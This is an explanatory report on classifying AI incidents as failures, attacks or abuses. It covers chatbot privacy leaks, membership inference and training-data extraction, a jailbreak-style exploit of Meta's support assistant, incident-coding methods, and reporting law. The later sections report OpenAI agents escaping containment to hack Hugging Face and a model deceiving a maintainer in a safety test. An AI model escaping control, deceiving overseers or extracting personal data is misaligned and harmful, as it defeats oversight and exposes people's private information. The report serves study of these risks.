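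Conversations can leak even if the model has memorised nothing. When Grok users pressed a button to share a chat, it created a link they could send to someone. In August 2025 it emerged that search engines could find these links. The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reported that Google had indexed nearly 300,000 conversations, while Forbes counted more than 370,000. Some included detailed medical questions, and one user had asked for a secure password. Hiding the account name gives little protection if the user has typed identifying details into the chat.

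OpenAI briefly let ChatGPT users make shared chats searchable by ticking a box. Google indexed more than 4,500 chats, some of them highly personal, Fortune (2025) reported. This was a failure rather than an attack, since nobody had to break in. Asking for consent with a checkbox would have helped, but perhaps not enough. OpenAI withdrew the option because people could turn it on by accident, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. Removing chats from Google also does not delete other copies. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes a researcher who found shared conversations on the Internet Archive.

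Other leaks come from ordinary web technology around the chatbot. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues examined 42 chat platforms in *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many platforms also sent users' email addresses, which lets a tracker connect a conversation to a person.

Such leaks may not all be AI incidents. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the AI service 302.ai left 17.6 million files in an open storage system, including more than 144,000 chat logs, though nobody has confirmed malicious access. The AI Incident Database's but-for test would probably exclude this case, because the fault was in ordinary file storage. But people tell chatbots things they would not type into most other websites, so the same storage mistake can expose more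 private information.

### Attack: membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. This matters most when being in the data is itself revealing. For example, if the bank trains a model only on customers who have missed loan payments, to predict which of them will catch up, an attacker who learns that a customer's record was in the data also learns that the customer has missed a payment.

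The attack relies on a model's tendency to be more confident about records it has seen. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The attacker obtains a person's details, including whether they caught up, and submits the details to the model.
2. The attacker notes the probability p that the model gives to the true outcome.
3. The attacker calculates the loss, −ln(p), which is small when the model is confident and right. If p is 0.95 the loss is 0.05, and if p is 0.70 the loss is 0.36.
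4. If the loss is at or below a threshold, say 0.10, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

The attacker can choose a threshold by training a substitute model on similar data and finding the value that best separates that model's training records from other records.

Suppose the attack identifies 600 of 1,000 customers who were in the data (members) but also wrongly picks out 400 of 1,000 who were not. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 60% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 40%. The attacker's advantage is

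advantage = TPR − FPR = 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points

Random guessing has an advantage of 0 points, and a perfect attack has an advantage of 100. Some studies instead report the average of the true positive rate and the share of non-members correctly identified. In this example, that average is 60%. Doubling it and subtracting 100% gives the same advantage of 20 points.

The advantage can be a poor measure of the risk to an individual. If the attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, this attack picks out 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so only 1.5% of its guesses of membership are right. A stricter threshold might have a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%. Its advantage is only 4.9 points, but it would pick out five members and about ten non-members, so about a third of its guesses would be right. An audit that reports only the advantage could make the stricter attack look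 harmless.

A more refined method, the likelihood ratio attack, takes account of how hard a record is to predict. The attacker trains substitute models and records their confidence on data inside and outside their training sets. The attacker then calculates

Λ = (probability of the observed confidence for a member) / (probability of the observed confidence for a non-member)

A value well above 1 suggests membership. A confidence score of 95% reveals little in a group where the model is usually 95% confident about everyone, but it suggests membership in a group where the model is usually 60% confident about non-members.

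### Attack: extracting ChatGPT's training data

Membership inference reveals that a record was in the training data, whereas extraction recovers the text itself. *Extracting books from production language models* recounts how, in 2023, researchers used simple, repetitive prompts to get an early version of ChatGPT to reproduce training text word for word. ChatGPT's safeguards had made memorised text harder to obtain but had not removed it from the model.

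Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond early chatbots. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, some models that anyone can download have memorised certain books so thoroughly that researchers could reconstruct nearly all of the text, and others have since extended this work to commercial systems. A model can memorise a patient's record in the same way, and reciting it, unlike reciting a novel, would violate the patient's privacy. Text can be extracted in ways the 50-token test does not cover, so a model that passes it may still reveal personal data under a jailbreak.

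Using suspicious prompts to extract personal data from a model's training data is an attack on confidentiality. If a customer asks an ordinary question and gets the same data, it is a failure. The developer can prevent both by keeping the personal data out of training, while blocking suspicious prompts helps only with the attack.

### Abuse: identifying and watching people

An abuser can use an AI system to violate someone's privacy even when the system leaks none of its own confidential data. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who uploaded screenshots from pornographic films to a face recognition platform to find the performers' real names. In another case, police arrested a man for stalking a female professor. He had used AI to make fake nude images of her and a chatbot in her likeness that shared her personal information.

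Chatbots may make it easier to look people up. Researchers at the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab are studying how people can use them to find others' personal information. It is a failure when a chatbot gives a user the wrong person's number, and an abuse when a stalker gets a victim's number from it.

Surveillance by organisations is harder to classify. The Dutch data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, a face recognition company, for processing Dutch citizens' biometric data without a legal basis. Clearview's product is designed to identify people from their faces whether or not they have agreed, so there is a good case for calling this harm by design. British Columbia's privacy commissioner found that Canadian Tire stores had illegally used face recognition on customers. A shop that does this to catch thieves collects the faces deliberately but may not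 intend to harm its honest customers. Without that intent, it would count as a failure in the three-way scheme, even though a manager chose the practice and the cameras worked.

### Why small groups are easier to expose

A privacy attack can also discriminate, because membership inference is often more successful against people from small groups. One reason is that each record in a small group has more influence on what the model learns about that group. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* that, under simplifying assumptions, a record's effect on the model's output is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the group. Removing one record from a group of 50 would then have about 100 times as much effect as removing one from a group of 5,000.

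They tested this on six real datasets, including COMPAS, and one artificial dataset. They divided the people in each dataset into four subgroups by whether they belonged to the privileged group and whether their true outcome was favourable. They then ran three membership inference attacks on decision trees, random forests and neural networks, averaging the results over 20 runs. The smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed. Five methods for making models fairer did not remove this pattern, and none consistently reduced the risk across all models and datasets.

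Two of the attacks probably overstate the risk. They choose the threshold that works best on the records being tested, but a real attacker would not know which of those records were members. The overstatement is greater for small groups. With 50 members and 50 non-members, the best threshold would show an average advantage of about 11 points even if the model revealed nothing, compared with about 1 point for 5,000 of each. Averaging over many runs does not remove this bias. However, the bias cannot be large in the main results for real data, because when Suleymanov and colleagues trained random forests with a privacy protection, one of these two attacks did little better than guessing against every subgroup in the bank, COMPAS and medical data.

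### Differential privacy and its uneven cost

That protection was differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record matters much. In its basic form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, because a membership inference attack's true positive rate (TPR) cannot exceed e^ε times its false positive rate (FPR). If ε is 1 and the FPR is 1%, the TPR is at most 2.7%. Suleymanov and colleagues used an ε of 8 for their main neural network tests, with a small additional allowance. At that level e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the formal limit rules out very little. The protection they measured was much stronger than the limit guarantees.

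For neural networks, developers usually limit how much each record can change the model at each training step and then add random noise. The noise can overwhelm what the model learns about a small group. Suppose the bank randomly raises or lowers the number of people in each group who repaid their loans by up to 10. In a group of 10,000 with 9,000 repayments, the repayment rate would stay between 89.9% and 90.1%, but in a group of 50 with 45 repayments, it could fall from 90% to 70%.

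In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups in several tasks. A model that classified faces by gender was less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap. In one test from *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 points for well-represented classes and by 68 points for an underrepresented one. But on two other datasets, the minority did not always lose more accuracy.

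The 2026 study also shows that group size is only part of the explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after Suleymanov and colleagues applied differential privacy to random forests that had no fairness method. "Favourable" and "unfavourable" refer to people's true outcomes.

| Data | Unprivileged, unfavourable | Privileged, unfavourable | Unprivileged, favourable | Privileged, favourable |
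|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −25 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Bank marketing, by age | +4 | +2 | −40 | −35 |
| COMPAS, by race | +13 | +14 | −30 | −37 |

In the artificial data, nearly all of the loss in accuracy fell on the smallest subgroup, which made up about 2% of the records. In the two real datasets, the models became less accurate for people with favourable outcomes in both groups, because they predicted unfavourable outcomes far more often. On COMPAS data, accuracy fell slightly more for the privileged group, white defendants, so the loss does not always fall on a disadvantaged minority.

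Differential privacy can also narrow the gap between two groups merely by reducing accuracy for both. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for small groups in X-ray classification and in predicting patients' deaths. But it describes another way of providing differential privacy, PATE, which had less uneven effects than the usual method at similar levels of privacy.

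### The chatbot Lee Luda

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, raised both privacy and discrimination problems. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, it attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release. In January 2021 people complained that it used racist, homophobic and ableist language. Media reports led South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, to investigate.

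The commission found that the developer, Scatter Lab, had trained and run the chatbot on private messages. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the company used about 9.4 billion sentences from the messaging service KakaoTalk. It had collected them from about 600,000 users of two of its other apps. Verdict reports that the data included information on 200,000 children under 14, and that training data containing names later appeared on GitHub.

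In April 2021 the commission found eight violations of the privacy law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won ($92,900), or about 15 cents for each person whose messages it had used. Some users later sued the company, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment as under appeal.

Scatter Lab used the messages deliberately, but there is no sign that it wanted to harm the people who wrote them, so this was a failure. The chatbot's hateful remarks were a separate failure if it made them in ordinary conversation. Scatter Lab needed the writers' permission to use their messages, and it needed a separate measure, such as filtering out hateful sentences, to make the chatbot less hateful.

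Some users were reportedly abusive towards Lee Luda. Abuse in the three-way scheme requires someone to use AI to harm another person, so insulting a chatbot does not count. If users deliberately provoked hateful remarks, as users did with Tay, that was an attack. The commission's decision dealt with personal data, so it does not settle whether they did. The AI Incident Database lists Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) under an incident titled "Korean Chatbot Luda Made Offensive Remarks towards Minority Groups", so someone looking for privacy incidents by title would miss it.

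### Who was responsible in 202 incidents

Unauthorised use of data, as in the Scatter Lab case, was a common problem. Hadan and colleagues analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC collection. Two researchers coded the reports and resolved disagreements in meetings. An incident could have several causes, and these were the most common.

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
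| Lack of informed consent or transparency | 81 (40%) |
| Abuse of AI tools | 54 (27%) |
| Breach of legal requirements | 32 (16%) |
| Poor business ethics | 22 (11%) |
| AI errors, malfunctions or inefficiency | 21 (10%) |

Hadan and colleagues held AI developers and their partners responsible in 67 incidents (33%), malicious people in 51 (25%), organisations that had adopted AI in 38 (19%), government authorities that had adopted it in 20 (10%) and the algorithm itself in only 14 (7%). These are judgements based on public reports, which seldom reveal how a company made its decisions. The incidents also cover more than privacy, since the most common type, with 78 cases, involved fake content, impersonation or sexual images made without consent.

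Even so, many of the organisations responsible chose to use people's data without properly asking, rather than making a technical mistake. Attacks seem rare by comparison. Six incidents involved someone bypassing an AI system's safeguards, and three were data breaches. But people can complain about a fake image or a change to a privacy policy, whereas the victim of a membership inference attack has no way of noticing it. Victims and the general public revealed 76 of the incidents, and AI developers revealed only six.

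## How coders sort mixed incidents, and what the counts show

Researchers who compare thousands of incidents usually give each one a single main label, so they need rules for incidents that fit several. "Whose Risks Count?", the November 2026 study of what companies tell investors about AI, comes with detailed rules. For the study, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. About two-thirds came from the OECD's monitor of news reports, and the rest from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the similar AIAAIC collection. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled every incident using a codebook, a written set of instructions for coders.

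### Applying the rules to the Meta incident

The codebook has 24 risk types, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the coder must choose one. For close calls, the coder applies six rules in a fixed order. The last two concern biased systems and political fakes. The table shows how the first four apply to an incident in which hackers got Meta's support assistant to send them password resets for other people's Instagram accounts. The study gives only the final label for this incident, so the last column is an interpretation.

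| Rule | How the coder decides | Meta incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who drove it | A person deliberately using AI to harm is malicious use. A system failing on its own is misinformation or an AI safety failure. | The hackers acted deliberately, which suggests malicious use |
| 2. Target | Harm to specific victims is fraud or manipulation. Harm to a population is disinformation or surveillance. | The victims were particular account owners, which suggests fraud or manipulation |
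| 3. Data or system | Exposed personal data is a privacy risk. An attack on the AI system is a security risk, even if data leaked as a result. | The hackers exploited the assistant, which suggests a security risk |
| 4. Information or action | Wrong information is misinformation. A wrong action is a lack of robustness. | The system sent links to the wrong people, which suggests a lack of robustness |

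Allmendinger and colleagues labelled the incident "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". This is reasonable, because their definition of that type covers AI systems that someone has attacked or exploited. But a coder who applied the rules in order and stopped at the first that seemed to fit would choose malicious use, and then fraud or manipulation. Rule 1 has no option for attacks on AI systems, so the coder must already have decided whether the assistant was the hackers' tool or their target. The same judgement separates abuse from attack in the three-way scheme.

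The label also leaves out Meta's missing email check. If the same fault had done harm without any hackers, coders would probably have classed it as a lack of robustness or a privacy risk. The codebook has a separate field for whether someone misused the system, and who, so the data record some of the overlap, but the study's main counts use only the risk type.

Coders choose the risk that the reports centre on, so journalists influence the label too. Early articles about an incident like this may focus on the hackers, while a later investigation may focus on the missing check. A coder who read only the early articles could label the incident differently from one who read only the investigation.

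### How often coders agree

Two coders will agree on some labels by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into failures and everything else, and agree on 90. If each calls 50 incidents failures, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If each calls 90 incidents failures, they would agree on about 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44, although they still agree on 90.

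Allmendinger and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 between Opus 5.5 and a human coder on 100 incidents, across all labels. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, the two models' kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the risk type and 0.66 to 0.84 for who had deployed the system.

These figures are high, but they measure how consistently coders apply the rules, not whether the rules are good. Two coders who both overlook Meta's missing check will still agree. Two models from the same company may also tend to code incidents similarly, so the comparison with a human is the stronger evidence, even though it involved only one person and 100 incidents.

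Human coders agreed less in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Two people independently coded a random sample of 150. Their agreement was acceptable for the kind of harm but only moderate for the failure mode, so the study treats its findings about failure modes as provisional. Counts of abuses, attacks and failures may have the same problem, because those classes also depend on how the harm came about.

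The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which two experts classified ten incidents. Agreement was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the European Union's AI Act, measured by a weighted kappa, which gives small disagreements less weight than large ones. With only ten incidents, changing one label changes the simple rate of agreement on a category by ten percentage points.

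The same test measured how often each language model repeated its own answer when given an incident three times. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Rerunning the same instructions on the same incidents with a model like Haiku 4.5 could noticeably change the counts.

### Which incidents companies disclose to investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,901 incidents where a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after. In half of these, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk by its next filing, though the share varied by kind of incident.

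| Kind of incident | Share whose risk type companies never disclosed |
|---|---|
| "System failures": false information, unreliable systems and attacks on AI systems | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 55–64% for each type |
| "Social system harms": disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power | 98% |

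The pattern does not follow the three classes. Attacks on AI systems and ordinary errors are both in the first row, while abuses appear in two rows, with fraud in the second and disinformation in the last. Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference depends on who bears the harm. A faulty or hacked product can cost its maker money directly, whereas the public bears most of the harm from disinformation and seldom has a claim against the company. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it directly because they had data on disclosures and not on costs.

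The counts also depend on how broad the categories are. When the researchers matched incidents to filings by seven broad domains instead of 24 risk types, the share of social system harms counted as undisclosed fell from 98% to 58%. Under the broad domains, for instance, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers counted as disclosing damage to the whole information ecosystem.

Even with 24 types, the test is lenient. A company passes if it mentions the right kind of risk, and Microsoft passed for one incident by saying that "AI algorithms may be flawed." The share of undisclosed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies added AI risks to their filings after ChatGPT's release. But only about 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warnings to refer specifically to the incident.

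The Meta incident counts as disclosed because of the company's January 2026 warning to investors. The study treats Meta's quarterly report of 30 April as the next filing after the incident, but Meta discovered the breach only on 31 May, so it could not have addressed the breach in that report.

The mix of incidents also differs between the full collection of 9,001 and the 1,901 linked to listed companies. Malicious use makes up 43% of the full collection but only 8% of the listed-company incidents, mainly because the records often name no organisation that built or deployed the AI. AI safety failures make up 13% of the full collection and 30% of the listed-company incidents.

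### Was there no attacker in 95% of incidents?

A 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021 provides the most striking evidence that failures predominate. It was carried out by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, and the law firm bnh.ai. According to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), 95% of the incidents were unintentional, meaning they involved no attacker, which leaves about eight that did.

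Whether 95% of AI incidents are failures depends on where Brennen's analysis put abuses. Its examples of unintentional incidents include discrimination, user error and data drift (changes in the data a model receives). Its examples of intentional incidents include data poisoning, model extraction and membership inference, all attacks on AI systems. Neither list includes using AI to harm other people, as in a deepfake scam.

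Brennen also defines an AI incident as an event caused by an AI system's "undesirable or unexpected behavior". Many abuses would not qualify, because the system does what its user wants. The 95% figure is therefore better evidence that failures outnumbered attacks than that abuse was rare. The period it covers ended before ChatGPT's release and the surge in generative AI that followed.

Hoffmann, whose six mechanisms do include abuse, found a more even mixture in the random sample of 200 AIID incidents. AI failure in the narrow sense contributed to 89 of them, or 45%. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built one to do harm. Both are abuses in the three-way scheme, so this uncertainty does not affect the total for that class. The total for failures would be higher than 89 if some of the other incidents involved poor human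 oversight or integration harm, which Hoffmann counts separately.

### A security collection with the opposite result

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the ten main risks of applications built on large language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared this expert ranking with 6,639 labelled records. Of these, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, which collects reports of harm.

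Security records thus make up 95% of this collection, the same share that incidents without an attacker made up in the 2021 analysis. The two figures are compatible because a vulnerability database lists software weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them, so a record may involve no attack and no harm. Under the AIID's guide, such a record would usually count as an issue rather than an incident.

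The collection also contains many records that have little to do with language models. Lambros and Wilson searched the vulnerability databases for AI-related keywords, and 2,394 records in the collection were outside the scope of OWASP's list. At least 2,052 of these must have come from the vulnerability databases, because the collection has only 342 harm reports. Lambros and Wilson nevertheless describe the out-of-scope records as real AI harms, such as biased hiring tools.

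Mixed cases were a problem here too. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three separate categories: misinformation, abuse of AI as a weapon, and evasion of filters designed for text. When the language models that sorted the records labelled something a prompt injection, they were right about 93% of the time, but they were right only 13% of the time when they labelled something a weakness in the databases that language models search for relevant text. Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts statistically, but they acknowledge that no correction can fix categories that human reviewers also struggle to separate.

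Experts ranked prompt injection first among 20 candidate risks, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers actively defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public. If so, the low count is partly due to those defences, and relaxing them because the count is low would be a mistake.

### Has malicious use overtaken failures?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) publishes automatic labels based on MIT's taxonomies. The table compares the database's May 2025 page with its July 2026 page.

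| | May 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled incidents | 869 | 988 | +119 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 157 | 283 | +126 |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 270 | 261 | −9 |
| Main cause: human | 375 | 281 | −94 |
| Intentional | 362 | 416 | +54 |

Malicious use seems to have overtaken failures within 14 months, but new incidents can't explain the whole change. The malicious use category grew by 126, although there were only 119 additional incidents in total. The number of incidents with a human as the main cause also fell by 94, and adding incidents can't make a category smaller. Some existing incidents must therefore have received new labels or dropped out of the labelled set.

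New labels are the likelier explanation for the changed counts, because the tool that assigns them was still under development. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented the tool as a proof of concept in April 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Repository describes repeated improvements based on spot checks. Both pages define an "other" option for intent and timing, but only the July 2026 page shows any incidents under it. Neither page explains the change.

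Relabelling probably accounts for much of the rise in malicious use. If new abuses had caused the rise, intentional incidents should have increased by a similar number, but they increased by 54 and stayed at 42% of the total. The exact contribution of relabelling is impossible to calculate from these totals, because the labels for intent may have changed at the same time.

There is better evidence that the mix of reports has changed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* used one tool to classify incidents from every year. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving a lack of capability or robustness fell. A change of labelling tool can't explain this trend, but growing press interest in deepfakes might.

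The table also doesn't show that abuses now outnumber failures in the three-way scheme, because MIT's taxonomy puts discrimination and misinformation in separate domains, and many of those incidents are also failures. On the July 2026 page, 560 of the 988 incidents (57%) are unintentional.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it counted | Labels per incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel and bnh.ai, reported by Brennen | 169 public incidents, 1988–2021 | One | 95% without an attacker |
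| Hoffmann | 200 random AIID incidents | Several | 45% involved an AI failure |
| AI Incident Database, July 2026 | 988 incidents with MIT labels | One | 29% malicious use, 26% AI safety failures |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 incidents from three databases | One | 43% malicious use, 13% AI safety failures |
| Lambros and Wilson | 6,639 records, mostly of software weaknesses | One | 95% security records |

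The source of the incidents affects the counts most. A collection built from vulnerability databases will be full of security problems, and one built from news reports will reflect what journalists cover. The source may matter even when the categories are the same. The third and fourth rows both use MIT's domains and one label per incident, but malicious use makes up 29% of incidents in one and 43% in the other. The OECD's news monitor supplied most of the incidents in the fourth row, which may explain part of the gap. The difference in coders may also explain part of it.

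The press covers some classes of incident more than others. Hoffmann notes that the AIID overrepresents events that attract attention or relate to current debates, and suspects that integration harm is underrepresented. A fake video of a politician makes the news the day it appears, but it took an evaluation covering six years to show that gunshot alerts in Chicago were delaying responses to emergency calls.

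Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is still an open problem when one incident ends and another begins, and whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuous episode, including any later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident. When they were unsure whether two records described the same incident, they kept them separate, because wrongly merging two incidents would erase one, while failing to merge two records of the same incident would only leave a duplicate. This is a sensible way to preserve information, but it tends to make totals too high.

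### Ten incidents and four sets of shares

The number of labels can change the result even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the invented bank records ten incidents in a year.

| Number of incidents | What happened | Classes that apply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The chatbot gives customers the wrong payment date | Failure |
| 2 | A stranger exploits a missing identity check to see a customer's balance | Failure, attack |
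| 1 | A stranger exploits the missing check to get a list of customers, then has another AI system write them scam letters | Failure, attack, abuse |
| 1 | A fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write scam letters | Attack, abuse |
| 2 | A fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask a customer for money | Abuse |
| 1 | A fraudster has AI write a scam letter, and the bank's faulty payment model misses the resulting transfer | Failure, abuse |

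Seven of the ten incidents involve a failure, four an attack and five an abuse. An analyst could report them in any of these ways:

| Method | Failure | Attack | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, choosing failure first, then attack | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| One label, choosing abuse first, then attack | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Several labels, as a share of the 10 incidents | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Several labels, as a share of the 16 labels | 44% | 25% | 31% |

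All four rows are correct, but the bank could claim that failures cause most of its incidents or fewer than a third of them, depending on which row it cites. If coders give each incident only one label, the shares depend on which class they put first when several apply. If they can give several labels, the shares add up to 160%, which would be confusing in a pie chart but accurately shows how often each class played a part. Hoffmann's 45% comes from this second method, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of abuses and attacks.

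Counting people instead of incidents would change the shares again. If one of the voice-cloning frauds had 1,000 victims and every other incident had one, that single abuse would account for 99% of the people harmed.

### Reporting, exposure and the rate of harm

A rising count is often taken as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts combine at least three things. In simplified form:

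recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot. The table gives invented figures for the bank's chatbot in each of two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 4 million |
| Harmful answers per million conversations | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 200 |
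| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 40 |

Recorded incidents quadrupled and actual harm doubled, but the chance of harm in any one conversation fell by half. Someone who saw only the number of recorded incidents might conclude that the bank had made the chatbot worse.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate the trends in exposure and harm per exposure separately, then combine them into four categories. A problem is escalating when harm per exposure rises and exposure does not fall. It is mitigating when exposure rises but harm per exposure does not, concentrating when exposure falls but harm per exposure does not, and receding when harm per exposure falls and exposure does not rise. If the estimates are too uncertain to show a trend, the problem is unclassifiable. The problem with the bank's chatbot would be classed as mitigating. That label helps in judging the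 chatbot's safeguards, but it could mislead the public, since twice as many answers did harm in the second year.

They tried the method on US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two fully matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries each described one case. Because an entry can cover a single person or a pattern, the 12 from 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Six of these were about individuals, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

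The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase reliably measures how the danger changed. A statistic that a company chooses to publish can add thousands of harms to one year's total, even if similar harms went unrecorded the year before. Mengesha and colleagues therefore use database counts only as a minimum for the true amount of harm.

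Comparing trends removes some of this bias. If journalists report 10% of harms every year, twice as many reports means twice as many harms. But the share reported may change. For example, after a widely covered death, journalists may look for similar cases, and families may recognise what happened to them and come forward.

The share of incidents that the press reports can also differ between classes in the same year. Suppose there are 1,000 failures and 100 abuses, and the press reports 2% of the failures and 30% of the abuses. A database built from press reports would contain 20 failures and 30 abuses. Abuses would make up 60% of the database but about 9% of all incidents, even if every label were correct.

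## What the class decides in law and in incident response

Incident databases depend largely on what journalists cover, but some laws now require companies to report incidents to the authorities. These laws rarely name attacks, abuses or failures, but how an incident came about can determine whether a company must report it, to whom and how fast. The class also affects the first hours of a response, when staff may have to choose between watching an intruder and switching a system off.

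### California's "critical safety incident"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report.

| Clause | What it covers | Class |
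|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury | Attack |
| 2 | A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm | Any |
| 3 | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | Failure |
| 4 | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Failure, even if nobody is harmed |

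The fourth clause excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. The first clause could also cover a failure in which a model copied its own weights without a human adversary.

The second clause has a very high threshold. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

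- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Most abuse therefore falls outside the law. A finance worker transferred $25 million after a deepfake video call, which is only 2.5% of the law's $1 billion threshold. The Chinese espionage group that used Claude in 2025 had people approve each break-in, so its campaign arguably had meaningful human oversight. Human involvement makes a cyberattack a clearer case of abuse, but it can also exclude the attack from the law's definition.

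The focus on actual harm was deliberate. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists an amendment to the bill that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The law's whistleblower section has a wider definition, which according to FindLaw also covers unauthorised access to weights that damages property.

In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A break-in that injures nobody can qualify only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, under the second clause, or if a model deceives its own developer, under the fourth. The UK AISI test would probably not have qualified either, because Mythos 5 deceived a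 software maintainer and not Anthropic.

California may close this gap. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules after alarm over rogue AI incidents (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

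### "Serious incidents" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

- A person dies (10 days) or suffers serious harm to their health (15 days).
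- Critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption (2 days).
- Someone breaches duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights (15 days).
- Property or the environment suffers serious harm (15 days).

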